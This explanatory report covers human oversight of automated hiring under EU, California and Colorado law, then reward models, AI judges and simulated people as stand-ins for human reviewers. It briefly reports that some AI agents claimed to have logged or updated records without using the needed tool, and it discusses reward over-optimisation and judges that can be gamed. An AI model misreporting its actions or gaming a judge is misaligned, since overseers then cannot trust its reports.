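Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies that supply systems the Act classes as high-risk to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These systems include tools for screening job applicants, scoring credit and deciding on public benefits. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the employer or agency using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article requires a person to read every application, although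 for remote biometric identification two people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

Under the AI Act as published in July 2024, these duties apply to hiring tools from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying that date to 2 December 2027 at the latest. Employers therefore need to check the EU's Official Journal for an amendment before relying on the August 2026 date.

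| | GDPR Article 22 | AI Act Article 14 | California | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the duty | A significant decision based solely on automated processing | A high-risk system | A significant decision without human involvement | An output that materially influences a decision; for review, also an adverse outcome and a request |
| What the person must know | Enough to be competent to change the decision, under the guidelines | The system's capacities and limits, and the risk of automation bias | How to interpret and use the output | The output's purpose, limits, inputs and main factors |
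| What the person must see | All relevant data, under the guidelines | Enough to interpret the output | The output and other relevant information | Relevant primary evidence |
| What the person can change | The decision | The use of the output, or whether the system runs | The decision | The decision |
| Who must prove what | The organisation must be able to show that it complied | The supplier must be able to show that the system complies | No presumption that a score influenced a person | The employer must rebut the presumption |
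| Whether software may help | No express bar | No express bar | No express bar | Reported bar on help with a requested review |

### Asking for a review in Colorado

People can't use a right to review if they don't know software was involved, and the EDPS points out that they often may not know. Colorado therefore requires a company to give notice before it uses a tool and a fuller disclosure within 30 days of an adverse decision. According to Staney, the adopted rules give the company 15 days to answer a request for more information. If the person asks for a human review, the company must confirm the request within 10 days and finish the review within 45.

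Suppose the employer rejects the applicant ranked 71st on 4 January 2027 and sends the disclosure on the last permitted day, 3 February. If she asks for a review that day, the employer has until 20 March to reply. By then it may have filled all the jobs. The Colorado Department of Law's August 2026 draft rules, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, would have required companies to suspend the adverse outcome during the review where possible. A suspension would help a tenant facing the loss of a lease more than an applicant for a job that starts in February.

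The employer may not owe her a review, because the statute requires one only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The August draft lists seven factors for judging this, including the size of the harm, whether it is reversible, the cost of the review and the company's capacity. A review is presumed reasonable if someone is severely and irreversibly denied a basic human need, such as housing. In every case the company has to prove, with specific evidence, that a review would be unreasonable. The adopted rules also set out when a company can decline a request, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026).

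Being denied an interview for a sales job probably doesn't meet the standard for that presumption, so cost would matter. If one in ten of the 950 rejected applicants asked for a review and each review took half an hour, the reviews would take about 48 hours of staff time. That is a lot for one vacancy, but less than the 83 hours it would have taken to read every application at the start.

The draft also describes two kinds of review. In one example, a tool predicts that a tenant won't pay rent, partly because of past violations of rental agreements. Investigations cleared the tenant of some of these violations, but the landlord's data don't show that. Checking the software would be pointless because it never had this information, so the reviewer must consider the tenant's evidence. In another example, a shop's software refuses a customer a credit card. The reviewer can end the review after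 confirming that the software worked properly and that the customer's credit score was below the threshold.

The credit card check is quick, but it can't reveal a bad rule. It would have confirmed many of the false Robodebt debts, because that software worked as intended. Whether a review can catch a bad rule therefore depends on which kind of review the reviewer chooses.

The draft treats a full reversal of the original decision as a sign that the review was meaningful. This is weak evidence, because someone who changed decisions at random would also reverse some of them. The required records are more informative, because they include the reviewer's identity and training, the times of the review, the evidence available and a written reason for the result.

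### Objections from business and replies

*Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) gives the US Chamber of Commerce's objections to a later draft, from October. That draft presumed that a tool's output had influenced a decision if the decision maker had reviewed the output and the decision was "consistent with" it. Crenshaw argues that this confuses correlation with causation. The presumption would apply even when a trained recruiter independently reached the same conclusion as an accurate tool, so employers would have less reason to pay for human review.

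He is right that agreement doesn't prove influence. If a tool and a recruiter are each correct 90% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree on at least 81% of yes-or-no decisions even if the tool has no influence. But people often defer to a tool's advice, and only the employer can find out what a recruiter read, so it is reasonable to ask the employer to produce the records. A recruiter who did an independent review spends some time keeping notes, but without the presumption an applicant would usually lose the argument.

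The Chamber wanted the department to drop the condition about consistency and use the reviewer's authority, understanding and independence as the test. The adopted wording that Staney quotes doesn't contain that condition. Its removal seems to have widened the presumption, which now applies even if the recruiter disagreed with the tool, and disagreement is only evidence for a rebuttal.

Crenshaw also asks the department to exclude tools that apply fixed criteria chosen by people, because such tools have no discretion. Robodebt is a strong reason not to exclude them, since its software had no discretion either and the problem was the fixed rule it applied.

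Crenshaw claims that the statute requires only a trained person with authority to override the decision. This omits half the definition, which also requires the reviewer to consider primary evidence, avoid defaulting to the output and understand how the output was produced. The August draft went further than the statute. It called for a reviewer who, whenever feasible, had not made the original decision and was not a subordinate of the person who had, and it required protection from retaliation and from pressure by senior managers. SIFMA (2026), a trade group for the securities industry, replied that competence and authority should matter, not organisational separation. A small firm may have nobody else who understands the decision. But a junior recruiter asked to overturn the head of recruitment has only formal authority, like the advisers in the Polish job centres.

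Businesses also objected to the timetable. AFSA (2026), which represents lenders, argued that a company cannot responsibly set up a review team within weeks, and asked for nine to twelve months after the final rules. SIFMA asked for enforcement to begin in January 2028. This is the businesses' best argument, since rules adopted in November leave little time before the law starts in January, but it supports a delay rather than a weaker standard.

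Consumer groups took the opposite position. In July, EPIC (2026), a privacy research centre in Washington, joined the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay in welcoming the department's use of its rulemaking power. EPIC reports that the three groups called for stronger rules at the department's October hearing, where EPIC's lawyer Kara Williams testified.

### Who enforces these laws

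In Colorado, only the attorney general can enforce the new law, so rejected applicants can't sue under it, although they can still sue under existing discrimination law. A company usually gets 60 days to correct a violation, unless it broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. For the first financial year, the legislature gave the state's law department $46,190 to implement the law, assuming the work needs 0.4 of a full-time employee. With so little staff time, the department can't check many hiring records, so the law depends largely on companies complying without inspection.

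Enforcement is also on hold. Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued in April 2026 over the Colorado law that this one replaces. The attorney general agreed on 27 April to suspend enforcement, according to Tech Jack Solutions, a technology site. Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that the suspension was still in place on 8 October. Staney wrote on 3 December that it would last until two weeks after the judge's decision, and that the rules had been adopted but were not yet final. Companies may therefore have duties from 1 January that nobody can yet enforce. The attorney general has also promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" once the hold ends, but Crenshaw complains that this phrase is undefined.

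On 11 November 2026 the European Data Protection Board chose automated decisions in recruitment as the subject of its coordinated enforcement for 2027. National authorities that choose to take part will examine whether employers who use automated screening respect people's rights not to face solely automated decisions and to see their own data. An investigation of ranked lists would have to deal with recruiters who took part but may not have read much, whereas Uber's case was about software acting alone.

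### Whether a simulated reviewer would count

Suppose the employer adds a second model that reads all 950 rejected applications and predicts what a careful recruiter would decide about each. It moves the applicant at rank 71 into the interview group. The second model may well improve the list, but better decisions do not by themselves satisfy these laws.

A simulated reviewer would not count as human involvement under Article 22 of the GDPR. Having one model review another's decision is still solely automated processing, and a person who demands human intervention is entitled to a human. Adding a recruiter to sign off might not help either. If the recruiter nearly always follows the simulated reviewer's recommendation, a court could apply the SCHUFA reasoning and treat that recommendation as the decision. The employer could still use the model where one of the exceptions permits automated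 decisions, with a person available to anyone who objects.

Article 14 of the AI Act also requires oversight by people, so the model could not replace the human overseers. It could help them, for instance by flagging applications where its output conflicts with the ranking. The overseers would then need to understand the limits of both models, and might defer to this model as readily as to the one that produced the ranking.

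In California, a decision made by the tool and the simulated reviewer would still lack human involvement, so the rules would apply. According to myctrl.tools' *7221(b)(1)(A)*, an appeal requires a human reviewer who considers the information the applicant sends and has the authority to change the decision, so a simulated reviewer doesn't qualify. But if the tools only assess ability to do the job, and meet the other conditions of that exception, the employer need not offer an opt-out or an appeal, so it could lawfully use the simulated reviewer.

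Colorado's statute excludes a simulated reviewer most clearly. It requires an "individual", and Staney reports that AI "may not assist" in a requested review. The second model's verdict also would not help rebut the presumption, because it is another automated output and not a person's independent review.

It is less clear how much other help the bar rules out. The August draft applied it to "ADMT", the statute's term for automated decision-making technology. The statute excludes tools that a person uses solely to summarise, organise, translate or draft information for human review. If the adopted rules use the same term, a reviewer could perhaps have a language model summarise a long file but not recommend a verdict. The summary could still omit the three years the applicant spent caring for a parent, so a reviewer who relied on it might never look at the primary evidence that the statute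 requires them to consider.

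## Reward models and AI judges as stand-ins for human feedback

A simulated reviewer for the 950 rejected applications must predict what a careful recruiter would decide. Developers can train a reward model on comparisons people have made, or give a general-purpose language model written criteria and use it as an AI judge.

### How comparisons become scores

Suppose the employer wants a tool to score cover letters. Recruiters' marks out of ten are hard to combine, because one recruiter's 7 may be another's 5. The firm therefore shows each recruiter two letters at a time and asks which is better. The reward model is usually a language model that developers have altered to output a single number, the score *r*, instead of text. For two letters, A and B, it assumes that

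P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

This is the Bradley–Terry model, named after the two statisticians who published it in 1952. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. If A scores one point more than B, the model predicts that recruiters will choose A about 73% of the time, since 1/(1 + exp(−1)) ≈ 0.73.

Training adjusts the scores to fit the recruiters' choices. For each comparison, the loss is

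−ln P(chosen preferred to rejected) = ln(1 + exp(−(r_chosen − r_rejected))),

and training reduces the average loss over all comparisons.

| A's lead over B | Predicted preference for A | Loss if the recruiter picks A | Loss if the recruiter picks B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 3.05 |

Confident mistakes cost the most, so they change the scores the most.

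If many recruiters see the same two letters and a share *p* of them choose A, the loss is lowest when A's score exceeds B's by ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which is about 1 when *p* is 73%. This difference is the same whether every recruiter finds the choice fairly close or 73% firmly prefer A and the rest firmly prefer B because they disagree about career gaps. In the second case, a firm that always picks the higher-scoring letter settles a dispute about values in the majority's favour, perhaps without knowing that the recruiters disagreed.

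The formula also puts every letter on one scale. If A leads B by one point and B leads C by one point, A must lead C by two, so the formula predicts that recruiters will prefer A to C 88% of the time. But recruiters might prefer A to B for its clarity, B to C for its evidence of sales experience, and C to A for its enthusiasm. No set of scores can reproduce that cycle, so the trained scores can only approximate these preferences.

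The predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score would leave them unchanged. A score of 4 therefore doesn't show whether a letter is good enough for an interview, and someone at the firm still has to choose the cut-off.

### After the labelling stage

A trained reward model can score letters that no recruiter has compared, so the employer can use it to rank all 1,000 applicants' letters. A chatbot developer can generate 16 answers to a question, score them with a reward model, and show the user only the one with the highest score.

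Developers also use the scores to train the model that writes the answers, through reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to the same request, the reward model scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a common version of this method that subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. For example, scores of 1, 2, 3 and 6 become about −1.1, −0.5, 0 and 1.6, so training encourages the last answer and discourages the first two. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, partly to limit over-optimisation, in which the predicted score rises while real quality falls.

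People take no part in this loop. If recruiters made 20,000 comparisons and the reward model then scored two million answers during training, there would be 100 automated scores for every human choice. The standard also stays as it was when the recruiters made their comparisons. If the firm later decides that three years of caring for a parent should not count against an applicant, the reward model will keep reproducing the recruiters' old choices until someone collects new ones. Direct preference optimisation, a method from 2023, trains the answering model on the comparisons without a separate reward model, but people still take no part after making the comparisons.

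### Feedback from written principles

In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic used a model for part of the labelling. A model first answered harmful requests, then criticised and rewrote its answers using a written principle, and the developers trained it on the rewritten answers. In the next stage, a model compared pairs of answers and chose the one that better fitted a principle. The developers trained a reward model on these choices and used it to guide reinforcement learning. People still wrote the principles and compared answers for helpfulness, but they no longer labelled which answers were less harmful.

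A short list of principles is easier to inspect and dispute than thousands of individual choices. But applying a principle that favours the more respectful answer depends on how the model interprets "respectful". If that interpretation differs from what the principle's writers meant, someone has to read the model's choices, not just the principle, to find out.

Later methods gave models a larger role. Sun and colleagues describe *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), in which a model judges its own outputs and then trains on pairs built from those judgments. Their own system, DITTO, uses written criticism as well as scores. A model drafts an output, a judge scores it and explains what went wrong, and the model tries again using the criticism. Training uses both attempts, so the finished model doesn't need the criticism.

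Sun and colleagues tested this on ten tasks that involve simulating human behaviour. The average result was 0.533 for the original model, 0.678 after training on scores alone and 0.726 when written criticism was added. The gain is easy to interpret on a task that has fixed answers and tests whether a model can keep track of people's false beliefs. Criticism raised the result on that task from 0.82 to 0.93. It also raised the result on a social-skills task from 0.42 to 0.47, but the grader there was itself a language model, so DITTO may only have got better at producing answers that an AI judge scores highly.

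### Judges with a rubric

An AI judge doesn't need the firm's own comparisons. Its prompt contains a rubric, which is a written list of criteria, and either one output to grade or two to compare. The employer could tell the judge to look for evidence of selling and ignore career gaps, and could later change that policy by editing a sentence. The person who writes the rubric therefore helps set the aim of the whole system.

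*Human-on-the-Bridge* (Bousetouane, 2026) builds a method on this division of labour. Experts write the scoring guidelines, the tricky test situations and the roles for the model "jurors". Software then runs the tests repeatedly without the experts. Bousetouane used this method to test AI agents in finance, healthcare and code generation, in 470 runs of 50 turns each. Some agents claimed to have logged or updated something without using the necessary tool.

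Software can detect that failure by checking the claim against a log, so the juror's judgment matters little. Bousetouane therefore separates such findings from the jurors' subjective scores and gives the two different weight as evidence. He is affiliated with ProofAgent.ai, whose software ran the tests, which is another reason to rely more on the failures that others can verify. With cover letters, a judge's report that a letter doesn't mention sales experience is easy to check, unlike a finding that the letter is insincere.

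### How often judges agree with people

The rate at which people agree with one another is a useful comparison for an AI judge's accuracy, though it isn't a strict upper limit. A judge that matches human labels 65% of the time is doing badly if people agree with one another 95% of the time, but rather well if they agree only 65% of the time.

Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, tested 50 open-weight judges, which anyone can download. On MT-Bench, a collection of chatbot conversations, the judges matched the human label 62.6% of the time on average. Agreement rose to 69.7% when the researchers showed each pair of answers in both orders and averaged the results. People agreed with one another 64.6% of the time.

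A judge can agree with people more often than they agree among themselves, because it can pick the popular answer more often than a single person does. Suppose that in every pair of answers, 77% of people prefer the same one. Two people chosen at random agree if both pick the popular answer or both pick the unpopular one, which happens about 65% of the time (0.77² + 0.23²). A judge that always picked the popular answer would match a randomly chosen person 77% of the time. In this simplified example, a judge that matches people 69.7% of the time must pick the popular answer in about 86% of pairs, compared with 77% for a single person.

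Such a judge is a better guide to popular opinion than one person, but its judgments aren't necessarily right. The more closely it follows the majority, the worse it serves the other 23% of people. The 50 judges range from very small to very large models, so their average understates what the better ones can do.

### TASTE and the judgment of research

People often disagree about which research is worth doing, and the answer may not become clear for years. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI judges share the preferences of experienced researchers in AI safety, the study of how to prevent AI systems from causing harm. A language model wrote 135 research proposals in response to 45 questions, such as why defences that score well on tests fail against new attacks. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them worked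 on each question, first alone and then in pairs, where they discussed their disagreements and revised their scores.

Before discussion, researchers agreed with members of the other pair on only 53% of comparisons, little better than chance. Agreement rose to 68% after discussion when Baig and colleagues counted only judgments that a researcher held with strong confidence. They then kept pairs of proposals that a strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart, and limited how often any one proposal could appear. They estimate that people agree 77% of the time on the remaining 92 pairs. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

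The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the 92 pairs, and the weakest agreed on about 41%. Each result has a margin of error of roughly ten percentage points, so almost all the models were statistically indistinguishable from guessing. The human estimate is also uncertain because it comes from 85 pairs, but it is well above the models' results.

One cause was that models didn't follow the rubric, which told judges not to dwell on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it. Their written justifications suggested that this factor drove 42% of their predictions when both proposals came from the same question, compared with 5% when the questions differed. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs from different questions, which implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs from the same question. Models did 17 percentage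 points better on those 18 pairs when the researchers removed the question from the prompt. The sample is too small to show how large the effect is, but it does show that judges don't always apply the instructions in a rubric.

Examples of the researchers' preferences helped some models and not others. The models often used the examples to infer which techniques a particular researcher liked. That may help predict the same researcher's next score, but it doesn't help with a proposal that uses an unfamiliar technique.

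A reader of the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that the test didn't allow enough resources for a considered opinion. The researchers did have only 90 minutes to assess 15 proposals alone, or six minutes per proposal, and then an hour to discuss them. But more time might not have been enough for the models. Extra reasoning raised Fable 5's result from 48% to 60%, but none of the other four models in that comparison improved in both of the test's formats.

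Baig and colleagues point out that Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol performed near chance on TASTE, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. The weakest model scored below 50%. With 92 pairs, that may be due to chance, but it could also mean that the model consistently values something the researchers don't.

TASTE measures agreement with researchers who felt sure of their view, and nobody has carried out the 135 proposals to see which would have produced useful results. The results therefore don't show that models have poor research judgment in general. If the researchers share a mistaken preference, a model with better judgment would score lower for disagreeing with them. But a judge that agrees with these researchers 60% of the time would often give the wrong feedback to an organisation that wants a substitute for theirs.

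### Position, length and self-preference

AI judges can favour an answer because of where it appears, how long it is or which model wrote it. These biases are worse than random mistakes because they skew results in a consistent direction, and someone who knows about them can exploit them.

Position bias is the easiest to measure, because a tester only has to swap the two answers. In TASTE, a model's stated probability that a proposal would win changed by up to 25 percentage points when the order was swapped. Across Mukherjee and Sitaram's eight sets of comparisons, averaging over both orders raised the judges' agreement with human labels by about five points, and by more than twelve on one set. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026), which tested 14 models on 502 questions, counts an answer as correct only if the model gets it right in both orders. Under this rule, a model that always chose the first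 option would score zero, and one that guessed at random each time would score 25% instead of 50%.

Scoring one output at a time avoids the problem because there is no order to swap, but the judge then can't compare two outputs directly. In TASTE, Fable 5 did about as well scoring outputs individually (58%) as it did comparing pairs.

Length can mislead a judge even when it sees each pair of answers in both orders. LLMBar, a set of comparisons, includes adversarial pairs in which the worse answer looks better on the surface. The 50 judges agreed with the human labels on only 45.6% of these pairs, averaged over both orders. A rule that always picked the shorter answer would have been right on 79.9%. On the easy part of LLMBar, the median judge was right 89% of the time. The adversarial pairs were designed to mislead, so these figures don't show how often length misleads a judge in ordinary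 use. But applicants who know that a judge rewards length or polish can mislead it in the same way by padding their letters.

Correcting one bias can expose another. Averaging over orders lowered the judges' accuracy on the adversarial pairs from 48.3% to 45.6%, because the position bias had been masking part of the length bias.

Mukherjee and Sitaram then trained a small classifier on the judges' internal activations, the numbers a model computes on the way to its verdict. It picked the answer people preferred in 84.6% of the adversarial pairs. Much of that accuracy came from length and similar cues, but the classifier still reached 68.6% after the researchers removed the influence of nine surface features. A judge that gives a wrong verdict may therefore still have the information for a right one. But the classifier had to learn from human labels, so an organisation that wants to correct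 a judge this way still needs people to provide them.

In hiring simulations by Xu, Li and Jiang, self-preference gave applicants who used the employer's own model an advantage of 23% to 60%. Hiding the author's name doesn't solve this, because the judge may favour writing in its own style. The bias could also build up in training if a model learns from a judge of the same family, since the judge would reward habits the two already share.

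### Panels of judges and their shared errors

An employer might hope to cancel out these faults by using several judges. In *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025) combined ten AI judges, each of which scored answers on one quality, such as truthfulness or clarity. They measured success with R², the share of the variation in the target scores that a prediction explains. The best single judge reached 0.353, the average of all ten reached 0.498, and a small neural network that learned to weigh their scores reached 0.578.

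But the target scores came from a language model playing 14 characters, including a child, a professor and a chief executive, rather than from people. The experiment therefore shows that a panel of models can predict another model's scores better than one judge can, but not how much a panel would improve predictions of real people's scores. The panel may have done better partly because its members judged different qualities, so employers shouldn't expect the same improvement from ten copies of one judge.

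Averaging works by letting independent errors cancel. If each judge's error has variance σ² and any two judges' errors have correlation ρ, the variance of the average of *n* judges' errors is

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*).

With independent errors (ρ = 0), ten judges reduce the variance by 90%. With a correlation of 0.5, they reduce it by only 45%, and adding more judges can never reduce it by more than half. The formula covers only errors that vary from case to case. If every judge takes half a point off for a career gap, the average is also half a point lower.

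Taking a majority vote among AI judges helps less when they make the same mistakes. Five judges that are each right 70% of the time reach the right majority verdict about 84% of the time if their mistakes are independent, but only 70% of the time if they all fail on the same cases. Voting can also lower accuracy when each judge is wrong more often than right. Five independent judges with the 45.6% accuracy found on the adversarial LLMBar pairs would reach the right majority verdict only 42% of the time.

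In *Vibe Coding on Trial*, Ullah and Serwadda (2026) studied panels of one to six AI models that check database queries written by AI models. A panel accepts a query only if every member judges it correct. The researchers avoided majority votes partly because they can amplify a shared bias. To determine whether a query was actually correct, they ran it on ten test databases and compared the results with those of a query written by a person. Small panels of strong models accepted fewer wrong queries while still passing many good ones, but performance depended heavily on which models were on the panel. The researchers also tested panels that excluded the model that wrote the query, since it might favour its own output.

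Requiring a unanimous vote can keep out more bad queries, but it can also reject more good ones. If three judges each accept 20% of bad queries and 90% of good ones, and their mistakes are independent, the panel accepts only 0.8% of the bad queries but rejects 27% of the good ones. If all three wrongly accept the same bad queries, the panel still accepts 20% of all bad queries. Ullah and Serwadda consider false acceptances the worse error because a person can review a rejected query. An employer that required a unanimous vote for an interview would also need people to review rejections. Otherwise, a single judge that penalizes career gaps could exclude the applicant at rank 71.

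Choosing models from different developers may reduce shared errors, but models that learned from similar text and similar human preferences can still make the same mistakes. Mukherjee and Sitaram cite another 2026 finding that judges can agree closely with one another and fall well short of human agreement. An employer therefore has to compare some of its panel's verdicts with those of recruiters who have read the same letters, rather than rely on how often the panel's members agree.

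## Simulating particular people and their moral choices

A reward model trained on several recruiters' comparisons predicts what recruiters in general would prefer. Sometimes an organisation wants one person's view instead. The employer with 1,000 applicants might want to know what its head of recruitment, who is on leave, would decide about the applicant at rank 71. It could use a simulated person, a model prompted or trained to answer as a particular individual or a member of a group.

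### What the model knows about the person

The easiest method is a demographic prompt, which gives the model a few facts such as age, sex, education and politics, and tells it to answer as someone who fits them. The head of recruitment doesn't have to do anything. With more effort, the firm could give the model her answers to earlier surveys, or the transcript of a long interview about her life and opinions. It could also show the model applications she has already judged, perhaps with her reasons. In most of the experiments below, researchers put this material in the prompt before the new question and did not retrain the model.

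*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known test of using interviews to simulate particular people. An AI interviewer spoke to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, asking about their lives and their views on current issues. The participants then answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and behaviour, took a personality test and played economic games for real money. They repeated all three tasks two weeks later. A language model read each participant's interview transcript and answered the same questions as if it were that person.

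The headline result was 85%, which *Identity from the Outside* (2026) warns is not the rate at which the simulations gave the right answer. People don't always repeat their own answers, so the researchers calculated

normalised accuracy = (simulation's agreement with the person) / (person's agreement with their own earlier answers).

The simulations matched 68.85% of the participants' survey answers, and participants matched 81.25% of their own answers two weeks later. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 0.85.

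In 2026, Park and colleagues repeated the analysis with a newer model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The last column below shows each average divided by the participants' average agreement with themselves.

| What the model received | Agreement with the person | Divided by self-agreement |
|---|---|---|
| No model: always give the most common answer | 59.3% | 75% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% | 76% |
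| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 87% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

A rule that uses no information about the individual therefore scores 75% on the normalised measure, and adding demographic facts barely raises that score. The interview adds about ten percentage points of real agreement, a substantial gain but much smaller than a reader might infer from "85%" or "92%".

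Dividing by self-agreement can also make a simulation look better on people who are less consistent. If one person repeats 60% of her answers and the simulation matches 54%, it scores 90%. If another repeats 90% and the simulation matches 72%, it scores only 80%. The score can even exceed 100%, because a model that always predicts someone's usual answer can match her more often than she matches herself. Similarly, an AI judge can agree with people more often than they agree with one another.

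The interview contained the answer to about one survey question in ten, and a basis for inferring it for about another four in ten. For example, a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. For the remaining half, the model had to rely on how people in general tend to answer. Most of the two-hour interview was also unnecessary, since agreement fell only from 69.4% to 67.1% when the researchers deleted a random 80% of each transcript.

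None of this helped with the economic games, in which participants decided how much money to share or risk. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulations were off by 0.27 to 0.29 on average. Predicting the average choice for everyone would have been off by 0.28, and participants' own choices differed from their earlier ones by 0.21. This is a warning for an employer that interviews its head of recruitment about her principles, because she may say that career gaps don't matter to her and still pass over people who have them.

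Three of the researchers co-founded Simile, a company that sells simulations of human behaviour, and a fourth holds shares in it. They designed the study and collected the data before the company existed, but made the later revisions afterwards.

### Digital twins on unfamiliar questions

Survey answers predict other survey answers well, but a stand-in for a decision maker has to deal with new cases. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, using models of real individuals that they call "digital twins". Each twin had its human counterpart's answers to more than 500 questions on personality, reasoning, economic preferences and other subjects. They then ran 19 new studies on topics from privacy to luxury goods, and compared people with their twins on 164 outcomes.

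To measure accuracy, they divided the gap between the two answers by the range of the scale and subtracted the result from 1. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the gap is 1/6 of the range, so accuracy is 5/6, or 0.833.

| What the model received | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| No model: random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
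| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| All 500-odd answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The hundreds of extra answers made no significant difference to accuracy compared with demographic facts alone. They did improve correlation, which measures whether the twins of people who give high answers also give high answers. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people who rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4. Demographic facts might produce a guess of 3 for both, while the full twins might say 3 and 5. All of these guesses are off by one point, but the full twins put the two people in the right order. Still, a correlation of 0.20 means that the twins' answers account for only about 4% of the variation between people. Changing the model or its settings raised the correlation to 0.23 at best.

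Most of these results came from GPT-4.1, a 2025 model. A newer model might do better, though the interview-based simulations barely improved with one, matching 68.85% of answers with GPT-4o in 2024 and 69.4% with Opus 5.5 on a slightly different set of questions. The type of question probably matters more than the model. Park and colleagues removed survey questions that duplicated the interview, but still predicted views on familiar social topics. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* used many newly written tasks, which are closer to what a recruiter faces with an unusual application.

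A model can also have a low average error without learning anything about the individual. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) asked models to fill in personality questionnaires for particular people, using text those people had written. Many models gave answers close to what is typical of the population, which produces small errors for average people and large errors for unusual ones.

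The twins' errors were sometimes biased in one direction. For example, the twins were more accepting of hiring by algorithm than their human counterparts were. An employer that asked simulated applicants whether they objected to its scoring tool could therefore get a more favourable answer than real applicants would give.

### Learning from past decisions

A record of someone's decisions is the kind of data closest to what is needed to simulate a recruiter. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) collected 4,200 decisions from 32 trained annotators, who compared pairs of chatbot answers and chose the first, the second or "neutral". Afterwards the annotators watched a replay of their work and explained their reasoning aloud. The researchers showed a model up to eight of an annotator's decisions and asked it to predict other decisions by the same person.

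In the best overall set-up, with eight decisions and the spoken reasons, the model predicted annotators' judgments correctly 58.1% of the time for harmlessness and 55.8% for helpfulness. Without information about the annotator, the same model scored 48.2% and 50.0%. Examples from the annotator being predicted worked better than examples from someone else, by three to four points on average, so the model was learning something specific to that person. The reasons helped most, and records of clicks and reading times often made predictions worse.

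But the method did not reliably beat a rule that always predicts the label each annotator uses most often. It was also weakest when an annotator disagreed with the majority, which is when a personal simulation would be most useful. In those cases, the model predicted the annotator's choice only about 36% of the time. A model of the consensus would score zero there, but guessing at random among three options would score 33%. Annotators who often disagreed with the consensus were harder to simulate in general. If the head of recruitment is the only person at the firm who values time spent caring for a parent, a simulation of her may well be wrong about the decision on which the firm wanted her opinion.

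The four models in this study were well behind today's best. He and colleagues also did not ask annotators to repeat any decisions, so nobody knows how often they would have made the same choice again. The 58% figure may therefore be closer to what is achievable, or further below it, than it looks.

### Differences that disappear within a group

An organisation that only wants to know how opinion divides may not need to predict any individual correctly. Errors about individuals can cancel out, but only if the simulated people differ from one another as much as real people do, and they usually differ less. The twins' answers varied less than people's in 154 of the 164 outcomes. In the 2026 analysis by Park and colleagues, the standard deviation of simulated answers was 70% of that of real answers with demographic prompts, and 87% with interviews combined with survey answers.

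Simulated people's attitudes are also too predictable from their politics. The average correlation between attitudes and ideology was 0.26 for the real participants, 0.57 for simulations from demographic facts, and 0.38 for the richer simulations. A demographic prompt therefore tends to produce a typical conservative or a typical liberal, without the mixture of views that real conservatives and liberals hold. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) call this flattening and argue that it can harm the groups that models misrepresent this way.

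Flattening could hide a disagreement from the employer. Suppose 60 of 100 recruiters would ignore a career gap and 40 would count it against the applicant. If the simulated recruiters split 95 to 5 in the same direction, the majority view is still correct, but a manager would wrongly conclude that nearly all recruiters agree.

Some results are better for groups than for individuals. In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) simulated members of the LISS panel, a Dutch household survey, using the members' earlier answers. Using these answers brought the distribution of simulated responses closer to the real one, especially on topics linked to stable values. However, predictions for individuals remained limited, and the simulations did not reproduce how answers to different questions were related.

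The accuracy of a simulation should also be compared with that of simpler methods. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) measures error by the share of answers that would have to move to another option for the simulated and real distributions to match. On questions the language model had not seen, from survey families it had seen, its error was 4.5%, compared with 5.1% for an ordinary statistical model based on demographics and 5.6% for using the national figure for every group. The language model's advantage over the statistical model was about one answer in 160. The Pew Research Center, a large American polling organisation, does not use AI to simulate public opinion, according to *Pew Research warns AI-generated polling and fake respondents threaten survey accuracy* (2026).

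### Virtual democracy, step by step

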